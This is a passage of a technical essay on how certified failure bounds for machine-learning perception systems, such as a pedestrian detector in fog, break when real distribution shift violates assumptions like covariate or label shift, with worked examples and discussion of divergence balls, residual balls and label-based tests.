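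The second system is a simulated car that must reach the top of a hill. A neural network estimates its position from noisy images. The guaranteed success probability was 99.91% from two starting states, but in both the car was already moving fast and only about three or four steps from the goal. The new data for this system came from the same noise level as the original data, so only the synthetic agent faced a shift.

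In a small side experiment with the agent, halving the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed success probability from 3.6% to 99.98%. With coarse tiles, the model includes many moves that the real system never makes. Peper and colleagues name model size as the main limitation, since finer tiles need more data and computing time.

The median confidence of 78% over tiles also doesn't justify 78% confidence in the bound. Peper and colleagues report the median because tiles with little data would dominate the minimum, but the guarantee needs the true error probabilities to lie inside the intervals in every tile. The probability of that can't exceed the lowest confidence of any tile. Step 1 has a similar gap, because the published algorithm divides the permitted error probability among the estimates within a tile but not among the 576 tiles.

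Finally, the model draws the surroundings afresh at every step, so it excludes lasting fog. If an engineer built it from 4,000 images in the running example's target mix, the interval for the miss rate would run from about 3.2% to 4.4%. The miss rate in permanent fog is 12%, far outside that interval, and collecting more data only makes the interval narrower. Adding the weather to the state, as Watson and colleagues do with light, would solve this. With three kinds of weather, the agent with 576 tiles would need 1,728 tiles and about 346,000 estimates instead of 115,000.

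## What is lost when the real shift breaks the assumed structure?

A certified bound covers the distributions in its shift model, and the real target may not be one of them. Total variation distance limits the damage, because it caps how much the probability of any event, including a failure, can differ between two distributions. For the real target Q and any distribution Q′ in the shift model,

Q(failure) ≤ Q′(failure) + TV(Q, Q′) ≤ certified bound + TV(Q, Q′).

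The true rate therefore exceeds the bound by at most the distance from Q to the nearest distribution in the model. Nobody knows that distance in advance, but each structured model has its own version of this inequality, and that version shows which change causes the harm.

### When the failure rate within a context changes

Let r_P(x) and r_Q(x) be the failure rates at input x under the source and the target. Reweighting gives each input its correct share of the target but still uses the source failure rates, so it estimates E_Q[r_P(X)]. The true rate is E_Q[r_Q(X)], and the difference is

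true rate − reweighted rate = E_Q[r_Q(X) − r_P(X)].

The error is the target average of the change in the conditional failure rate. At each input, that change cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two conditional distributions of Y, so the error is at most the target average of this distance. (If X is only a context, the conditional distributions have to include the image as well as Y, because a failure depends on both.)

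In the running weather example, a fifth of the fog in the source is dense. If all the fog in the new city is dense, the failure rate in fog rises from 12% to 30%. The true overall rate is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.4%, but reweighting still gives 3.8%. This estimate is 3.6 points too low, which is fog's 20% share of the target times the 18-point increase in its failure rate.

The tightest exact bound from 4,000 labelled samples was 4.6%, so it also fails. Its 95% confidence level accounts only for sampling error, and more source data would lower the bound towards 3.8%, further from the true value.

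The total variation limit can be much larger than the actual error. Four fifths of the foggy images in the source show light fog and none in the target do, so the total variation distance between the two sets is 80%. This gives an error limit of 0.2 × 80% = 16 points, while the actual error is 3.6 points. The engineer needs true answers for target images to find the actual error.

Reweighting can even move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the new city's conditions are 75% clear day, 20% dusk and 5% fog, which is less fog than in the source, but all of the fog is dense. The true rate rises from 2.5% in the source to 2.85% in the new city. Reweighting gives an estimate of 1.95%, because it adjusts for the smaller share of fog but not for the change in density.

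### When a class becomes harder to detect

Under label shift, the engineer relies on the source error rates twice, once to estimate the class shares and again to average over them. Write q_k and r′_k for the true share and failure rate of class k in the target, q̂_k for the estimated share and r_k for the source failure rate. Then

true rate − reported rate = Σ q_k (r′_k − r_k) + Σ (q_k − q̂_k) r_k.

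Take the earlier question of whether an image contains a pedestrian, and count both misses and false alarms as failures. In the source, the detection rate is 0.94 and the false-alarm rate is 0.02. In the target, 30% of images contain a pedestrian, but fog cuts the detection rate to 0.70. The alarm rate is then 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.224, and the inversion gives a share of

(0.224 − 0.02) / (0.94 − 0.02) = 0.22.

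The engineer reports an error rate of 0.22 × 6% + 0.78 × 2% = 2.9%, but the true rate is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 2% = 10.4%. Of the 7.5-point gap, 7.2 points come from the outdated miss rate (6% instead of 30%) and 0.3 points from the wrong class share (0.22 instead of 0.3). The worst-class bound also fails. It was supposed to cap the error rate at 6% for any mix of the two classes, without any target data.

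The formula counts a missed pedestrian as an absent one, so the estimated share falls as the detector gets worse. If the detection rate dropped to about 0.33, the target's alarm rate would be 11.2%, the same as in the source. The engineer would see no change in the predictions and report the source failure rate of 2.4%, although the true rate would be 21.6%. The label shift test that compares predictions would not detect the change either, because it relies on the same assumption.

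The estimated share is more sensitive to a fall in the detection rate when the detector was already poor. A 5-point fall lowers the estimate by about 5% of its value for the good detector, but by half for one that started with a detection rate of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20.

### Conditions that the source never contained

Suppose it never snowed during testing. An engineer who expects snow can assume that the detector always fails in it, as with the electric scooters. Unexpected snow is more dangerous. If the weather records have no category for it, it may be recorded as fog. If a quarter of the target's recorded "fog" is really snow, and the detector fails on half of the snowy images, the true rate is 0.5% + 0.9% + 0.15 × 12% + 0.05 × 50% = 5.7%, not the estimated 3.8%. By the inequality at the start, the error in the estimate cannot exceed 5 points, the share of snow, however badly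 the detector does.

Thams and colleagues model shifts as changes in the log-odds of recorded attributes. They prove that every distribution in their family gives positive probability to exactly the same cases as the source. The model can therefore make a rare condition common, but it cannot represent a real shift that introduces a new one.

A parametric family has a similar limit, although it can extend beyond the test data. The rendered-fog example gave a bound of 9.9% for all densities up to 0.6, assuming that failures never become rarer as fog thickens. Spray from a lorry leaves droplets on the lens that distort parts of the image, and no fog density produces this distortion. Widening the range of densities raises the bound but does not cover spray.

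Suppose that spray affects 2% of driving and the detector misses 60% of pedestrians in it. To cover spray, the bound of about 5% for the worst mix of fog would have to rise only to 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 60% = 6.1%. The increase is much larger on a drive with spray. If errors were independent, the detector would miss a pedestrian in all of three given frames with probability 0.6³, or 22%, compared with a limit of 0.41% for fog. But droplets stay in place from frame to frame, so the errors are likely to be correlated and the real figure could be as high as 60%.

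### Would a generic ball have done better?

In the dense-fog example, the bounds from all three generic balls still hold. The balls' radii were just large enough to cover the change in the weather mix, but even the tightest bound, 9.6%, is above the true rate of 7.4%.

The chi-squared and KL bounds hold even though the target has left those balls. Counting only contexts and failures, its chi-squared distance from the source has grown from 0.207 to 0.33, and its KL divergence from 0.092 to 0.115. But for a yes/no failure, only the change in the overall failure rate has to fit within the radius, so each bound tolerates a certain deterioration in fog:

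| Method | Bound | Highest failure rate in fog at which the bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 3.8% | 12% |
| Chi-squared ball | 9.6% | 41% |
| KL ball | 11.6% | 51% |
| Total variation ball | 22.5% | 100% |

This protection is a side effect of choosing the radius for another purpose. Suppose instead that the weather mix stays the same, but a new lens raises the failure rate in fog to 30%. The true overall failure rate is then 0.7% + 0.6% + 3% = 4.3%. An engineer who expects the same weather has little reason to choose a large ball, and a chi-squared radius of 0.01 gives a bound of 4.1%, which is below the true rate.

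A broken assumption can also lead to the wrong radius. In the label shift example, moving from a 10% to a 30% share of images with a pedestrian requires a chi-squared radius of 0.44, which would give a bound of 12.6%, above the true rate of 10.4%. But the engineer believes the share is 22%, which suggests a radius of 0.16 and a bound of 8.6%, below the true rate.

Since source data can't determine the radius, choosing it is an assumption about the future, just as choosing a structure is. But it's harder to discuss with people who know the roads and cameras. They may have an opinion on whether the detector could fail on 41% of foggy images. Few will have one on whether 0.207 is a reasonable chi-squared radius. (A residual ball makes the allowance for such changes explicit.)

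### Evidence from repeated experiments

Psychology offers an unusually direct check on covariate shift, because many laboratories have run the same experiments on different people. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 such studies, which tested 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The researchers took pairs of sites that had tested the same hypothesis and used the full data from one to predict the result at the other. From the second site they used only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and education. They then compared each prediction with the actual result.

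If covariate shift held, adjusting for these characteristics would be enough, and 95% prediction intervals would contain the target's result about 95% of the time. Intervals from two standard adjustment methods contained it less often. Their coverage was sometimes lower than that of intervals that ignored the shift, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Adjustment also did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the target's result. In one of the two projects, the organisers had invited laboratories with participants for whom they expected the original finding to hold, so even fairly similar sites violated the assumption.

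Jin and colleagues then asked whether the visible shift at least predicts the size of the hidden one. They split the difference between two sites into a covariate part and a conditional part, just as the dense-fog example splits its 4.9-point increase into 1.3 points from the weather mix and 3.6 from the density. If φ is the quantity being averaged and φ_P(X) is its source average at X, their measure of conditional shift is

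|E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)]| / sd_P(φ − φ_P(X)),

where sd_P is the standard deviation under the source. For covariate shift, they divide the change in the mean of each characteristic by its standard deviation and take the root mean square of the results. On these scales, the conditional shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift.

They explain this with a model of random shift, which divides the population into many small pieces of equal probability and raises or lowers the weight of each piece independently at random. No direction is special, so all standardised averages tend to move by similar amounts. The conditional part tends to move less because some of the variation in φ comes from the random assignment of treatments, which the shift does not change.

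This suggests an interval that extends the adjusted estimate in both directions by the covariate measure times sd_P(φ − φ_P(X)). These intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses without using any outcomes from the target. Intervals based on a worst-case KL ball also reached that coverage, but they were much wider, even though Jin and colleagues set the radius from data in a way they call unrealistic.

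In the weather example, the covariate measure is 0.35 when the three context shares are the characteristics. Failures have a standard deviation of 15.3 points within contexts, so the allowance is 5.3 points. The upper limit is 9.1%, which covers the true rate of 7.4%. The new lens does not change the weather mix, so the covariate measure and the allowance are both zero. The upper limit is then 2.5%, which is below the true rate of 4.3%.

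Jin and colleagues limit their claim to settings like these replication projects, where people try to keep everything the same and many small accidents cause the differences. They say the model may not fit a switch from recruiting students to recruiting middle-aged people. A new lens or a launch in a foggier city is the same kind of deliberate change. Jin and colleagues also say that the intervals are sometimes too wide.

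### Evidence from tables

Most other evidence comes from tabular data, such as census and hospital records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined 169 pairs of source and target in which a classifier lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy. They separated the part of each loss due to a change in P(X) from the part due to a change in P(Y|X). In 87% of the pairs, the change in P(Y|X) caused more than half of the loss. (Their introduction gives 80% for what appears to be the same count.) They present these examples in detail:

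| Prediction task | Source and target | Accuracy loss | Part due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi data | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
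| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income | Mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% |

They constructed the last shift by resampling Californians by age, because they found hardly any natural shifts that mainly changed P(X). Their selection favours shifts with large losses, so the 87% applies to the cases where a guarantee matters most, not to every change of location or year.

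Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main cause. When they added a census variable for how well people speak English, the accuracy loss from California to Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The added variable made covariate shift, a poor assumption with the original variables, a much better one, just as separating light from dense fog fixed the weather example.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 yes/no prediction tasks in which well-tuned models lose accuracy under a real shift. The losses range from 1.3 points, for predicting income in a different region, to 34.5 points, for predicting students' answers at different schools. Training methods meant for changing class frequencies did not remove the loss, even though its size across tasks was closely related to the change in class frequencies,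 which might suggest label shift. This is unsurprising if the distribution of inputs within each class also changes, and Gardner and colleagues say that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X).

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden factors that influence both inputs and outcomes would produce such mixtures. Fog is one such factor if it changes the images and also keeps pedestrians at home. When fog becomes more common, the images, the share with pedestrians and the appearance of the remaining pedestrians all change, so neither covariate shift nor label shift need hold. Only the joint distribution of images and outcomes at a given fog level stays fixed, so an engineer who records the fog level can still use a structured model.

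Reddy and colleagues report changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) in each of eight TableShift data sets. They measure each change by mutual information, which is how much knowing the environment reveals about the variable. Their figures for P(Y|X) can't be right, because seven of the eight lie between 1.9 and 2.1 and a yes/no outcome contains at most one bit of information. Applying the chain rule for mutual information to their other three columns gives values between 0.02 and 0.42. These are still positive, so the conclusion that P(Y|X) changes in every data set may still hold, but the changes would be far smaller than reported.

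Later papers do not always add independent evidence. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, describe changes in P(Y|X) as the main cause of performance loss across many examples, but they cite Liu and colleagues for this. Their own hospital data add one case, in which respiratory failure became a weaker sign that a patient was in hospital because of COVID-19 after the Omicron variant appeared.

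### Evidence from cameras

Liu and colleagues expect changes in P(Y|X) to be less common in vision, because people label images by looking at them. Their argument applies when X is the whole image. But practical guarantees for a detector often use a few recorded contexts instead, such as weather and time of day. Those records form a small table that omits many variables, so the tabular results are a reason for caution about these guarantees too.

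Image benchmarks also contradict exact label shift. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) say that real data typically violate the assumption to some degree, even in the textbook case of disease. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself. Their benchmark draws on 14 data sets, many of them image collections, in which the inputs within each class differ between source and target, including differences introduced by the rebuilt ImageNet test set mentioned earlier. Class frequencies in these data sets hardly differ between source and target, so a label shift correction would recover almost none of the accuracy lost on the rebuilt test set.

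Garg and colleagues then changed the class frequencies artificially, which gave 560 pairs of source and target. Popular methods for adapting a classifier to unlabelled target data often helped when the frequencies stayed the same, but often did worse than the unadapted classifier when the frequencies changed severely. Rebalancing the classes during training and correcting for the estimated target frequencies often recovered 2 to 10 points of accuracy. The benchmark measures accuracy, not whether certified bounds hold, and its simulated frequencies can't show how often both kinds of change occur together on real roads.

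Watson and colleagues studied a taxiing aircraft with a camera inside its control loop. Suppose an engineer had collected only bright images and written a contract that specifies error rates by position alone. Darkness would then be a conditional shift, and the contract would understate heading error rates by 37 percentage points on average. In the simplified model of the whole system, the worst-case probability of failure over two dark scenarios would be 55.1%, compared with the 3.0% calculated for bright ones.

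## Can the structure be tested, or relaxed without returning to a generic ball?

In the dense-fog example, the engineer certified a failure rate of 4.6% for a detector that fails on 7.4% of target images. Data from the new city could have exposed the mistake only if some of it was labelled. The car's own cameras collect unlabelled images easily, but labelling them takes more work because people have to check the images one at a time.

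### What unlabelled images can show

As mentioned earlier, unlabelled target images can show that P(X) has changed, but not whether P(Y|X) has.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* with a pair of problems, given here with round numbers. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a classifier can only choose a threshold, answering 1 below it and 0 above it. Source inputs are spread evenly over the whole range, and their true answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.

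The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which gets only the inputs above 0.9 wrong. Reweighting towards the target makes those inputs the only ones that count, so the threshold moves to 1. In the first problem, P(Y|X) stays the same and every target answer is 1, so the reweighted classifier is always right and the original is always wrong. In the second problem, every target answer is 0 and the results are reversed. The labelled source data and unlabelled target data are identical in both problems, so the engineer cannot use them to tell which problem they have. In a safety argument based on reweighting, the reweighted classifier's estimated failure rate would be 0% in both problems, although its true rate in the second is 100%.

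Covariate shift can also hold without helping. Ben-David and colleagues place the source inputs on the odd points of a fine grid and the target inputs on the even points, so any labelling of the even points is consistent with covariate shift. A classifier's error rates under two opposite labellings add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Ben-David and colleagues add that in a large input space the same input rarely appears in both samples, so almost any set of labels fits the assumption.

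This applies to camera images. If X is the raw image, even labelled target images can't refute covariate shift unless the engineer assumes that similar images have similar answers. If X is a recorded context, labels can refute covariate shift because every value recurs many times. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of samples needed for learning grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of these can be unlabelled target samples.

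In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for prediction sets that must cover every class. They construct two targets that look identical without labels but require different thresholds. Any method that covers every class in both must return unnecessarily large sets in one. As they point out, an assumption such as covariate shift or label shift avoids this result by ruling out some of the targets that fit the data. But the data can't be used to check whether the assumption ruled out the right ones.

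### A consequence of label shift

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) says that nobody can verify covariate shift or label shift without target labels, but unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift. Under label shift, images within each class look the same as before, so the target images must follow a mixture of the source's class distributions. The engineer can reject label shift if no mixture fits.

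Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn this into a test for two classes. It uses a score g(X), such as the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present:

1. Estimate the distribution of the score in each source class, and in the unlabelled target data.
2. Find the mixture of the two class distributions that comes closest to the target distribution. The remaining distance is the test statistic T.
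3. Simulate many data sets in which label shift holds, using the estimated class share, and compute T for each.
4. Reject label shift if the observed T is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

(The inequality in the last line of the published algorithm is reversed, apparently by mistake.) The comparison of predictions that Lipton and colleagues proposed can't test whether label shift holds, because it assumes label shift.

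The test needs a detailed score. In the earlier two-class example, fog cut the detection rate from 94% to 70%, and the alarm rate was 22.4%. Any alarm rate between 2% and 94% is a mixture of the two source rates, so alarms alone reveal nothing. Suppose the engineer also separates medium from high confidence, with these invented figures:

| Confidence | Source, pedestrian | Source, no pedestrian | All target images |
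|---|---|---|---|
| Low (no alarm) | 6% | 98% | 77.6% |
| Medium | 14% | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| High | 80% | 0.5% | 6.4% |

A mixture with 22% pedestrians matches the first row but predicts high confidence on 18% of images, nearly three times the observed share. No other mixture fits either. The closest has 15% pedestrians and still leaves a 6.3-percentage-point gap in the cumulative distribution, far more than sampling error would produce with 4,000 images from each city.

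Suppose instead that the fog completely hides 26% of pedestrians, so that their images get the same scores as empty streets, and leaves the others unaffected. The detection rate is again 70%, but the target scores are now an exact mixture of the source classes' scores, with 22% pedestrians instead of the true 30%. The test cannot reject label shift however many images the engineer collects, even though this kind of failure matters most for safety.

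Vaz and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations, where the test usually had high power but lost it when the target's negative class resembled the source's positive class. Estimates of the class frequencies have a related weakness. González and colleagues tested six estimation methods under several types of shift, and none was robust to all of them.

Even when a test detects a change, what the change means depends on the engineer's assumptions. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) interprets a deviation from the expected distribution as new class frequencies if P(X|Y) is assumed fixed, and as a change in P(Y|X) if P(X) is assumed fixed.

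### How many labels does it take?

With labelled target images, the engineer can measure the failure rate in each context directly. Suppose she wants to know whether the detector's failure rate on foggy images has risen from 12% to 30% in the new city. She labels 40 foggy images from that city and raises the alarm if the detector fails on 9 or more. The probability of an alarm is 4.4% if the rate is still 12% and 89% if it has risen to 30%.

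Fog makes up 20% of the target, so collecting 40 foggy images takes about 200 random ones, but only the foggy ones need labels. Without weather records, the engineer would have to distinguish an overall failure rate of 7.4% from 3.8%, which takes more than 300 labelled images for the same power. Small changes are much harder to detect. Distinguishing a 15% failure rate in fog from 12% takes more than 1,000 foggy images.

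Labels often arrive one at a time, and repeating an ordinary test after each one raises the false alarm rate. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) develops a test that can confirm a proposed label shift correction without a preset sample size. For fog, the simplest such test multiplies a running score by 0.30/0.12 = 2.5 for each failure and by 0.70/0.88 = 0.795 for each success. If the failure rate is 12%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the rate is 30%, the score reaches 20 after about 30 images on average.

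Passing such a test doesn't prove the structure holds. If the detector fails on 5 of the 40 images, the exact 95% upper limit on its failure rate in fog is still 24.5%. With that limit in the weighted average and the other contexts unchanged, the bound is 6.3%. If it fails on 12 of the 40, the upper limit is 44% and the bound is 10.2%, although the true overall rate is 7.4%. Labelling 200 foggy images and finding 60 failures would reduce the bound to 8.6%.

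Prediction sets that must cover each class need more labels. Han and colleagues set each class's threshold from labelled target data, using a binomial limit. For three classes, 95% coverage and 95% confidence, their formula gives finite thresholds only with at least 94 labels per class. The number of labels per class needed for accurate thresholds grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of classes and to the inverse square of the permitted error.

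### Relaxing one structure into another

An engineer who doubts that label shift holds can relax the assumption without using a ball. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the class frequencies depend on a recorded variable and fixes the distribution of the remaining inputs given the class and that variable. If the variable is fog level, the share of images with pedestrians can fall in fog, and foggy images of pedestrians can look different from clear ones. Only the appearance of a pedestrian at a given fog level has to stay the same.

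*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) lets the distribution of images within each class change, but requires the density ratio at a given image to be the same for every class. Some images can therefore become more common in all classes at once, but the model excludes fog that changes an image's density by a different factor among images with pedestrians than among images without them.

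These models are more flexible, but each still holds something fixed, and the same question arises about whatever that is.

### Residual balls in the running example

The engineer can reweight the contexts and also put a residual ball on the factor that the structure would hold fixed, as in Ai and Ren's combined method. Here the failure rate within each context may vary inside a chi-squared ball of radius ρ. A context with source failure rate r then contributes r + √(ρ r(1 − r)) instead of r.

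With ρ = 0.02, the rates rise from 1% to 2.4% on clear days, from 3% to 5.4% at dusk and from 12% to 16.6% in fog. The bound is 0.5 × 2.4% + 0.3 × 5.4% + 0.2 × 16.6% = 6.1%, compared with 3.8% from reweighting alone. (These figures treat the source failure rates as exact. With the upper limits from the 4,000 labelled images, the bound is about 8%.)

Dense fog raises the true rate to 7.4%, so this ball is too small. To reach 30% in fog, the radius has to be 0.18² / (0.12 × 0.88) = 0.307. What the engineer gains then depends on where she applies it:

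| Shift model | Radius | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting only | 0 | 3.8% |
| Residual ball in every context | 0.02 | 6.1% |
| Residual ball in every context | 0.307 | 13.0% |
| Residual ball in fog only | 0.307 | 7.4% |
| One generic ball | 0.33 | 11.5% |

The generic ball in the last row is just large enough to contain the same shift, counting only contexts and failures. It gives a tighter bound than applying the residual ball in every context, even though it also allows the weather to change, because the residual ball lets every context deteriorate by the full amount at once. The resulting distribution is at a chi-squared distance of 0.58 from the source, well outside the generic ball. The failure rate rises most in relative terms on clear days, from 1% to 6.5%. Applied to fog alone, the residual ball gives the true rate exactly, so the structure helps only if the engineer knows which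 contexts may have deteriorated.

A shared budget is a partial remedy. Suppose the engineer limits the average radius over target driving to R and lets the adversary divide this budget between contexts. The bound is then 3.8% plus √(R × V), where V is the target average of r(1 − r), here 0.0348. Covering dense fog requires R = 0.2 × 0.307 = 0.061, which gives a bound of 8.4%. The engineer no longer has to identify fog as the problem, but she must still judge how much could go wrong across all driving.

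These radii apply to how often the detector fails within a context. A ball around the images themselves would have to be much larger. Dense fog makes up a fifth of the source's foggy images and all of the target's, which is a chi-squared distance of 4. A ball of that radius would give a failure rate of 77% in fog.

A few labelled target samples can help decide where to put the ball. For tabular data, Lyu and colleagues start from the source model's prediction and use the target labels to fit a correction, with a penalty that keeps most of its coefficients at zero. The variables with nonzero coefficients seem to explain the change in P(Y|X). The number of labels needed grows with the number of variables that matter, but only logarithmically with the number considered. However, if the method leaves out a variable, that variable's relationship to Y may still have changed by too little to detect.

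### A limit on every density ratio

Causal sensitivity analysis uses a different kind of residual ball. Suppose researchers compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. An unrecorded factor, such as how ill each patient was, may have influenced who took it, so patients with the same recorded characteristics might still have different outcomes in the two groups. The researchers limit the effect of such factors by assuming that the density ratio of Y given X always lies between 1/Γ and Γ, for some Γ ≥ 1.

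Applied to a failure rate r, this limits the ratio for failures to at most Γ and the ratio for successes to at least 1/Γ. The worst case is the smaller of

Γr and 1 − (1 − r)/Γ.

For rare failures the first is smaller, so the bound is Γ times the reweighted rate. Reaching 30% in fog requires Γ = 2.5. Using this Γ in every context gives 2.5 × 3.8% = 9.5%, much lower than the chi-squared ball's 13.0% and also below the generic ball's 11.5%. Every failure rate is multiplied by the same factor, so the rate on clear days rises only to 2.5%. Using it in fog alone again gives 7.4%.

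Ai and Ren object that this model can be conservative because it has to limit the largest change. If a hidden factor has an unlimited effect in a few cases and little effect elsewhere, no finite Γ is enough, although an f-divergence may still be small. The same problem appears if the engineer applies the limit to foggy images instead of failures. The new city has no light fog, so the ratio for lightly foggy images is zero, which no finite Γ allows.

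### Choosing the radius

If the engineer estimates the radius from a small labelled target sample, Ai and Ren's guarantee requires the estimate to be independent of the data used to build the prediction sets, and at least as large as the divergence at every input. The second condition is hard to meet, because 40 foggy images contain no information about dusk. For fog itself, the engineer hardly needs a radius. The upper limit of 24.5% from 5 failures in 40 corresponds to a radius of 0.148, but the engineer can put 24.5% directly into the weighted average, as above.

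The company could also use past deployments to set the radius. Say it has measured the failure rate in fog in nine earlier cities, and the highest was 19%. If the new city is like a random draw from the same group, its rate is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it exceeds 19% with probability at most 10%. This corresponds to a radius of 0.046 in fog and a bound of 5.2%. The city with dense fog, where the failure rate in fog was 30%, would have broken this bound. For 95% confidence, the company would need 19 earlier cities. Companies also tend to start in places where their cars work well, which makes a later city more likely to be worse than all the earlier ones.

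If no such data exist, the engineer can report how the bound changes with the radius. In synthetic experiments, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) presents results in a similar way, plotting the estimated target risk beside the true one as a violation of covariate shift grows. For the chi-squared ball in every context, the bound in percentage points is

3.8 + 16.6 √ρ.

If the engineer tolerates a 5% failure rate, the radius can be at most 0.005. Under the other model, Γ can be at most 1.3. If only fog is in doubt, the detector can fail on up to 18% of foggy images.

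An obvious objection is that the residual radius brings back the arbitrary number that the structure was meant to remove. In the example, the number isn't much smaller, since covering dense fog takes a residual radius of 0.307, compared with 0.33 for a generic ball. Reporting a range of radii doesn't answer the objection, because somebody still has to decide which part of the range is realistic.

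The objection holds for a residual ball applied everywhere with a radius that nobody can justify. It is weaker when the doubt concerns a single context, such as fog, because the radius then represents a failure rate in that context. 40 labelled images can show whether a limit of 18% is badly wrong.
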